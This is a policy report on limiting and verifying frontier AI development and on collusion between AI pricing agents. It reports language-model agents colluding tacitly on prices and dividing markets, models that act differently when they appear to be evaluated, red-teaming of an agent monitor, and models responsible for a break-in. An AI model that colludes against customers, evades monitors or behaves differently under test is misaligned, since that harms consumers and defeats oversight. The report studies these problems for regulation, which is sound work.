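In the Cournot game, a ban on outputs from 27 to 50 made matters worse because one firm jumped to 50. AI developers would also look for the best option that a rule leaves open:

| Limit on | When developers know whether they comply | What they can still increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Before the run | Efficiency of algorithms, number of runs |
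| Pretraining loss | During or after pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | After training and testing | Abilities outside the tests, research |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | After classifying the jobs | Total compute, efficiency of algorithms |
| Use of new models in research | Before each use | Training of still stronger models |

When treaties limited battleships between the world wars, navies competed on cruisers instead. But a rule can also be intended to shift effort. Dean and Larsen want compute to move from research to serving customers, where they think it does little to speed up AI. A shift is dangerous when the easiest alternative is as risky as the forbidden activity, as Kaplan fears with reinforcement learning.

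Some of the displaced effort would produce no visible result until the limit ended. If a developer may not train a stronger model but may keep improving its algorithms, it builds up unused discoveries, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Thieves could pass these discoveries to a rival that accepts no limits, or the developer could break the rule and catch up very quickly. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called limits on models a fundamentally bad way to pace AI for this reason, and said he preferred limits on research compute.

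Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing down creates some overhang, including a limit on research compute, because the company can later move its chips back to research. They think an overhang makes a rule harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. They doubt a loss limit would be enough, because existing base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would still adopt one if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and improve it as loopholes appeared.

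Kaplan proposes that developers keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training, models' ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved. This combination leaves fewer ways around the rule, but it requires five difficult measurements, and someone has to decide what happens when the results conflict.

### Triggers, release conditions and judges

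A limit also needs a trigger, the exact event that brings it into force. A trigger based on released models would come late, because a developer's internal models can be more capable. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model had a capability score of 186.3, while its best released model had 179.4. Even testing every internal model would come late, because by then the model exists and could be stolen. The first trigger should therefore be something developers can forecast, such as loss, which researchers can predict before a training run ends.

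The condition for lifting the limit is harder to write. Pachocki gave an example of a milestone but no test for deciding whether a new monitoring method works. Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a strict condition would turn the limit into an indefinite ban, and a vague one would let developers continue whenever they wanted. Competitors may also abandon a pause with no visible end. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms would wait only about a year for safety to catch up. A fixed delay such as Amodei's cooling-off period avoids that problem, but it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned how to control the model. A rule could set both a minimum delay and a test, and state which side has to prove its case if the test is inconclusive.

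That burden of proof can matter more than the number in the rule. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic considered its private estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evidence like this would allow Anthropic to continue if the rule required proof of a breach, but Anthropic would have to stop if the rule required proof that it was still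 below the limit.

Pachocki's essay does not name anyone to make such decisions, and The Rupture Brief points out that each company would score itself on its own private code. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could at least repeat the measurements on unreleased models. Until there is a rule, each company decides for itself. On 30 November, for example, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Anthropic itself chose the trigger, the length and the judge for this limit.

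## Checking whether AI developers keep to a limit

When Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model, outsiders had no way to confirm that it was doing so. Verification means checks that let others confirm such a claim. Rivals need verification as much as the public does, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model each firm holds back only while it can see that the other is doing the same.

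Some checks work from outside a company, for example by tracking chips. Others depend on people inside it.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | In use in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and data centres | Who could run a large training job | Hidden chips, and what known chips are doing | In part, through export controls |
| Checking chip use | The size and type of a job | Gains from better algorithms | No international system |
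| Evaluators inside a company | Internal records, unreleased models, staff opinion | Whatever the company withholds | Yes, by invitation |
| Audits | Whether a company's claims and safeguards hold up | Anything outside the audit's scope | Yes, without a common standard |
| Incident reports | Failures that someone noticed | Failures that nobody noticed or reported | In part |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Work that few people see | In part |

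### Finding the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that relies on this. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, want to postpone superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

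The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, and each could gather its own evidence about the other. The main rules are:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a model.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations requires approval and monitoring, while smaller runs require neither.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (an Nvidia model), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
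- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much compute in training as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

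Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections of suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject tracking only new chips. Old chips may soon be a small share of the world's total, but there could still be enough of them for a secret project.

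### Checking what the chips do

A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need continuing physical access to the chips at first. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features on the chips will later reduce the need for inspections. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and an owner might defeat them by refusing to update the chips' software.

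The cap of 16 chips leaves some room for cheating. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would take only about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring is supposed to begin and approval is required. It would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold for the outright ban.

Better algorithms would also weaken the ban. If they cut the operations needed for a given result to a third every year, after three years the same 16 chips could match that two-year run in about four weeks. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm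 would be evidence of forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the centralised data centres and lists of researchers that such a treaty involves. They reply that superintelligence built by a private company could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world, and that narrow legal powers and joint international control would limit abuse. But this reply compares the treaty only with no halt at all, so it does not show that the treaty is better than a milder rule with fewer powers.

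Other objections are that the treaty is too lenient or would not last. Since the chips would still exist, a country that openly left the agreement could start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay that country by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues think the continued use of safe AI justifies keeping them. They also accept that their checks would fail if someone found a way to build AI with far less computing power. No such coalition exists, and they concede that the political will for one is missing. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding the stricter rules in stages.

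Even perfect chip monitoring could verify compliance with only some of the limits from the previous section. Counting operations doesn't directly measure pretraining loss, capability scores or the share of a company's research done by AI. Checking those limits requires looking at the company's records and talking to its staff.

### METR inside Anthropic

The most detailed public example is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

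METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each model became available to most employees, a date outsiders cannot work out from public releases. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the models itself.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's capability index, the combined benchmark score that Kaplan also used. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR considered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than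 other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and many of the experiments may lead nowhere.

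An enforceable rule would need a more precise estimate than METR reached, even with eleven weeks of unusually good access. If the law had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR's central estimate of about 2 times would have put Anthropic in breach. But METR also wrote that a figure near 1.3, which is under the cap, would not have surprised it.

METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Dean and Larsen's proposed limit on research compute would depend on this kind of check.

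Access widened in October, when Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, so that one group could repeat another's work.

### What Anthropic measures itself

In September, Anthropic published its own figures for the three measurements it had proposed. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the details.

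To measure AI's share of the research, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model used the findings to rate AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous.

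The rise is large enough that small errors in the ratings hardly matter. But they would matter a great deal under a limit of, say, 30%. An outside auditor would then have to check a sample of the ratings by hand, because a model's ratings of how its own company uses it are not reliable enough on their own.

The oversight figures come from more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August. A monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked roughly one in 47,000 of them. A second system, which reviews finished work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passed the 50 or so most urgent to people. These figures don't measure how much the monitors missed, so a low rate of blocked actions could mean either well-behaved agents or a weak monitor.

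Testing whether monitors work requires someone to attack them deliberately. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not confirmed this.

The compute figures cover a single week in July. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training, so a small share of compute does not prove that safety work is neglected. Figures from one week that the company chose would not be enough to check a binding limit, because the company could move jobs into other weeks.

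### Why secrecy and verification conflict

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's public report, but METR could say where something was missing and whether a finding depended on it. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Evidence that a developer is keeping to a limit can also help its competitors. If a rule limits how fast a developer may improve its algorithms, the best proof of compliance is a record of each improvement and how much compute it saved. An evaluator could add up the savings, but a competitor could see which ideas had worked and copy them. A list of bottlenecks would likewise help an evaluator judge how soon progress might speed up, but it would also show competitors which problems to solve first. If the rule is meant to slow everyone down, publishing this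 evidence could defeat its purpose.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for withholding something from the public does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

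Byrne's distinction removes much of the conflict within one country. A regulator or a second evaluator could see everything, under a duty of secrecy, and publish only whether the company had complied. Banks and arms makers already show governments information their competitors never see. The distinction helps less between rival states, which may not trust any common inspector and may suspect inspectors of spying. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty.

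Redaction sometimes removes less than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from what the report noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because METR was assessing whether agents could escape their developers' control, whereas in the autumn report it was assessing how quickly a company was progressing. Checking whether developers keep to a speed limit requires information about their progress, which is what companies most want to keep from competitors.

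### Auditors and the companies they depend on

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers depends on their consent, so it is least likely to happen when a developer has something to hide. The British government's AI Security Institute still tests the most capable models before release, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the institute.

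When an evaluator needs a developer's consent, the developer can also influence the terms of the evaluation. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR did its own testing over ten business days. It wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

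An auditor that a company hires, and can replace next year, has a financial reason to report good news. METR avoids the direct form of this conflict by taking no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, although it does accept free access and tokens from the companies it works with. It still depends on those companies for access, and has acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Staff can have conflicts too. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

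Despite these pressures, an auditor can embarrass a company that invited it in, at least when the auditor agrees with the company's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

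Nobody has settled who is qualified to audit AI developers. Signatories of the White House Accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December, but the Accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how two companies could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safeguards, or keep its riskiest systems out of the audit's scope. The gap she describes is real, though her company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards for auditors.

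A regulator could choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all developers, so that no company could dismiss an auditor that criticized it. The standards body Hassabis has proposed, which the industry as a whole would fund, could work this way. Auditors could still hope for jobs at the companies they inspect.

### Can audit methods keep up?

Even a fully independent auditor would need a method. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also wants an audit team to include an expert in every role on the development team, since nobody else could judge the work done in that role. Few people have these skills, and the developers compete to hire them.

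Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, both worry that auditors who work alongside the staff every day would make friends with them and find it harder to criticise them. This concern conflicts with Chiodo's first demand, because auditors also learn more when they spend more time with the staff. Rotating auditors between companies would reduce the attachment, but the auditors would know less about each company.

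The models are also becoming harder to test. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models' behaviour changed slightly on average. They tended to be more cautious and reason for longer when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer visibly do so. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not know how to solve this.

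Chiodo suggests observing models in situations that do not look like tests, such as ordinary use. Steinhardt replies that random samples of ordinary use reveal problems only after they have begun. An auditor probably needs both tests and observation of ordinary use, because a rule that relies on test scores works only to the extent that those scores predict behaviour outside the test.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

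Some breaches become known because something goes wrong. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. In September, a British parliamentary committee asked the government what reporting rules applied to cases like the Hugging Face break-in and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

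The main weakness of incident reports is that a company can't report what it has not noticed, and OpenAI did not know at first that its own models were responsible for that break-in. A developer might also break a speed limit and get a better model without causing any incident.

Whistleblowers can reveal a breach because they may know what a project is for as well as how many chips it uses. A secret project with hundreds of staff runs a high risk that one of them will talk. But this protection weakens as AI takes over the work. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks, fewer people see each task closely, and a future project might need only a handful of trusted employees. Records of what AI agents did could partly replace human witnesses if the company cannot edit the records.

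### The odds of detection

Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting a breach in each quarter. The chance that they miss it four times in a row is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so they have about a 59% chance of catching a breach that lasts a year. The chance of catching it is 36% if it lasts two quarters and 83% if it lasts two years.

Short breaches are hard to detect. At its recent rate of progress, OpenAI would need less than three months to reach a pretraining loss of 0.70. A developer that secretly did this in breach of a limit would have an 80% chance of finishing before anyone noticed.

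Adding detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods, each with a 20% chance of catching a breach in a given quarter, would together have a 49% chance of catching it within one quarter and a 93% chance within a year. They would do no better than one method if all three relied on the same records and the company had falsified those records.

Repeated checks can also keep missing the same types of breach. Suppose inspectors have a 40% chance per quarter of catching a breach of half the possible types, and no chance of catching the other half. The average chance of detection is still 20% in the first quarter, but after a year it is 44%, compared with 59% if every type had a 20% chance each quarter. It never exceeds 50%, however long the inspections continue. Adding a new kind of check may then help more than checking more often.

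Inspectors can also accuse developers who have kept to the limit. If each of five honest developers has a 5% chance of being wrongly accused each quarter, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be wrongly accused within a year. Under the simplest strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms race forever after a single breach, one such mistake could end the agreement. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but they would then miss more real breaches.

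## Collusion and deception between competing AI agents

AI agents that set prices can harm customers without anyone having decided to, whereas a developer has to decide to train a forbidden model, and inspectors can look for traces of that decision. American antitrust law handles such harm badly because courts look for an agreement between competitors. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes how this requirement developed. In 1993 the Supreme Court called tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by watching one another, "not in itself unlawful". Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, had explained in 1988 that although such pricing is undesirable, a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how competitors will react when it sets prices.

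Pricing agents may only need to see each other's prices to coordinate, while human sellers often have to talk first, which leaves messages and witnesses.

### How an algorithm learns to keep prices high

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known demonstration in 2020. They had two simple learning programs compete in a simulated market, using a method called Q-learning. Each program chose among 15 prices based on what both sellers had charged in the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations. For each situation, the program stored an estimate of the long-run profit from each price.

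A program usually chose the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried one at random, though less often over time. After each period, it updated the estimate for the price it had just used by combining the profit it had earned with the best it could expect from its new situation. A program could therefore learn that a price cut earns a good profit now but leads to a situation in which the rival charges less.

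The programs ended up earning roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. Nobody had programmed this punishment, and the two programs had no way to communicate.

The threat of a return to competitive pricing can make undercutting unprofitable. In this market each unit costs 1 to make, and the competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single period, is 1.47. If 100 customers arrive per period, each seller earns about 22 at that price and about 34 at the monopoly price of 1.92. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41, a gain of 7. But if the cut brings both sellers back to the competitive price, the seller earns over 11 less in every later period than it would have at the monopoly price.

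### Collusion or poor learning

Some researchers doubt that the programs learned all this. Hartline and colleagues report that Den Boer and two colleagues examined the algorithm in detail in 2022 and concluded that the simulations were not sufficient evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) draws on a distinction between genuine collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high, and spurious collusion, in which the programs simply have not discovered that undercutting would be profitable. In its own model, prices stop changing once the programs stop experimenting, and the sellers never learn how profitable undercutting would be.

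More experimenting should cure that problem, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. High prices can also come from a wrong model of demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses firms that repeatedly estimate demand and then choose the best price for that estimate. Their prices begin to move together even though each firm experiments independently. A firm that ignored its rival's price would then see that it lost few customers when it charged more and conclude that customers hardly care about price.

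Customers pay the same whether the collusion is genuine or spurious, but the remedy differs. Spurious collusion may end as soon as one seller gets software good enough to find a profitable price cut that they had all missed, but genuine collusion will not, because each seller fears that its rivals would punish a price cut.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which is too long for any shop to wait. Language models can set prices without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each copy saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or the fact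 that the competitor was a machine.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated an instruction not to undermine profitability, and agents given it earned close to monopoly profits. The other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and the average price was 1.69, still well above 1.47. When the researchers reran the first prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the average price was 1.79.

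To find out why, they searched the agents' written plans. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such text need not reflect what drives a model's choices, so the researchers reset the simulation to earlier points, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. Fear of price wars is therefore part of the cause, though the effect is modest. (The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which may have had some effect of its own.)

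A merchant could cause this in good faith. When asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion, ChatGPT answered that it would not.

Agents can also collude by dividing the market instead of fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms played a version of the Cournot game in which each chose how much of products A and B to make. Firm 1 could make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity of that product. Both firms used the same model, and neither knew that the game would last 50 rounds.

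In the run with GPT-4.1 that they describe in most detail, each firm ended up with one product to itself. Consumer surplus was 73% of its competitive level. The competitive and fully divided outcomes can be worked out from the costs:

| | Competitive outcome | Each firm keeps to its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Consumer surplus per product | 1,344 | 900 |

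A firm that re-entered its rival's market could earn an extra 200 in that round, but if the market division then collapsed, it would lose 356 in every later round. Because no agent returned to a market it had left, Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood this.

The result is better supported than the inference drawn from it. The prompt told the agents that making none of a product might be justified, "especially when marginal costs are high", so it partly suggested the division. The paper's appendix also quotes a Claude model planning to re-enter a market. But the difference in costs cannot explain the whole result, because in the competitive outcome each firm still makes about 27 units of its more expensive product, and the agents also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50.

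### When collusion breaks down

All these experiments paired near-identical agents, which makes coordination easier. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only short-run profit | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
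| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Customers did not benefit when the models differed in size, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Collusion took longer to develop with more sellers, although prices ended up highest with three.

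How a firm connects a language model to its shop can also affect whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheaper seller. Ordinary learning programs mostly reached competitive prices, though some took millions of periods. Language models that saw the full price history and named one price each period could keep prices high. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the models saw only a summary and issued a set of price probabilities every 25 periods. A regulator who inspected only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

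Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the experiments, but petrol stations are unusually easy to compare, and the pricing algorithms were not language models.

### Three ways to define the offence

If the law cannot rely on an agreement, it has to forbid something else, such as an outcome, a process or a kind of conduct by the algorithm.

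| What the rule forbids | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or market shares far from a competitive benchmark | Sellers with high costs, or with good reasons to specialise | Collusion that looks normal because the benchmark is wrong |
| Sharing data or using a common pricing tool | Shared tools that lower prices or fill empty flats | Separate agents that only watch public prices |
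| Prices that are not the seller's best response to the market | Sellers whose software learns badly or experiments too little | Sellers that act as if their costs were higher |

A rule on outcomes targets the harm directly, but the regulator has to know what competition would have produced. In Calvano's market, GPT-4 charged an average price of 1.69 with the second prompt. That is far above the competitive price for the actual unit cost of 1, but almost exactly the competitive price for a unit cost of 1.25, so a regulator who overestimated costs by a quarter would find nothing wrong. Market shares are no easier to judge, since two honest firms might each specialise in the product they are better at making.

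A rule on process is easier to apply, because investigators can find out which data went into a tool and who used it. But it would not have covered any of the laboratory agents above, which did not pool data and could communicate only through the market.

Hartline and colleagues propose a test of the seller's own conduct, based on regret, which is the profit a seller missed by not charging other prices. The audit works as follows:

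1. In each round, the seller records the probability its algorithm gave to every possible price, the price it then drew, and the quantity it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. Rare prices get extra weight, so if the algorithm charges 8 in one round out of ten, each sale at 8 counts ten times.
3. For every price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned most in the same rounds, with rivals' prices unchanged. The average gain from all these replacements is the calibrated regret.
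4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible unit cost and keeps the lowest regret, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level.

Suppose an algorithm sells a product that costs 4 per unit. At a price of 10, it sells 5 units per round and makes a profit of 30. At 8, it sells 10 units and makes 40. If it charges 10 in 90% of rounds and 8 in the rest, it makes an average of 9 less per round than if it had always charged 8. This shortfall is its regret, and it suggests that something other than the current market is keeping the price up.

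Fear of a price war is not a valid excuse, because step 3 leaves rivals' prices unchanged. The audit in effect imposes the order that Breyer thought no court could issue. It can do this because an algorithm's choices leave a record.

For each price a seller charged, the auditor has to check whether a different price would have earned more in the same cases. A cruder audit checks only whether one fixed price would have earned more overall. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that can recognise buyers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. This seller would pass the cruder audit because no single price would have earned it more, yet it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that the cruder audit can fail even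 without such private information, because one seller can manipulate the other's learning program into charging high prices while both pass.

The audit's main loophole is that its result depends on which unit costs the auditor accepts. In the example above, if the auditor accepted a unit cost of 6, both prices would earn 20 and the regret would be zero. The 2025 paper shows that Q-learning programs can pass this way when the auditor allows too wide a range of costs. It proposes investigating which costs are reasonable in that market, but this requires some of the judgement the test was meant to avoid.

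Honest sellers can also fail the audit. The original version required an algorithm to use every possible price occasionally, so a shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00 would fail. The newer version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried. A seller with bad software also fails, which Hartline and colleagues consider acceptable because good software is easy to get.

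A more practical obstacle is the amount of data the audit needs. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices and uses each at least 5% of the time. By the formula in the 2024 paper, an auditor would need about 290 million rounds for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 5% of the highest price. A shop that changed its price every second would take nine years to produce that many. The formula is a cautious bound, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the method still suits large online markets better than landlords. The auditor also lacks the necessary probabilities when a language model outputs only a single price.

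### The law in late 2026

American rules on pricing algorithms mostly concern how firms set prices. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce another firm into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

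New York's statute, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that gathers and analyses data from several landlords. Using such software can itself be the offence, even if the landlords never communicate with each other. San Francisco adopted an ordinance against automated rent-setting in 2024. Hartline and colleagues treat it as an outright ban on rental pricing algorithms and object that it also excludes algorithms that promote competition.

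The main federal case concerned RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data when it calculates a rent, and to train its models on non-public data only if it is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that limited rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the case against landlords continues, and that a federal court has let a group of states pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

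Courts have also become more willing to infer an agreement. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against competing Atlantic City hotels. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current non-public prices and occupancy figures to one pricing platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed the platform's recommendations. The court decided only that these allegations, if true, would be enough to infer an agreement. In a criminal case the government would still have to prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

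None of these rules clearly applies to two shops whose separate agents read each other's public prices and learn not to undercut them. California's definition might cover the shops if both used the same model, but someone would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

### Prevention, and agents that recognise each other

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, sort the methods people use against cartels into five groups and look for a counterpart to each among AI agents:

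| Method | Use against human cartels | Possible use with agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from tenders | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion from a platform | An operator can replace a banned agent with a near-copy |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first member to confess | Protection for the first agent to cut its price | False reports, and agents with no notion that they are colluding |
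| Monitoring | Statistical screening of bids | Logs of prices, messages and memory, with random audits | Agents may act alike only because they saw the same data |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Delayed data on rivals, a mixture of different models | Useful cooperation also becomes harder |
| Governance | Outside monitors, rotation of staff | Documentation, gradual release, a way to shut agents down | Too many interactions for people to review |

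Software cannot confess, but a leniency scheme proposed by Banerjee does not require a confession. A platform promises to compensate the first agent that cuts its price for any revenue it loses if the others retaliate. Each agent then has a reason to cut first, so prices fall and the platform never has to pay. Agents might still learn to take turns colluding and collecting the reward.

Changing the information agents receive is not a reliable remedy, though Keppo's results make it look promising. In one of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, a model that could not see its rival's prices inferred from its own profits how far below them it had to stay. The rival kept returning to a very high price, and both charged well above cost.

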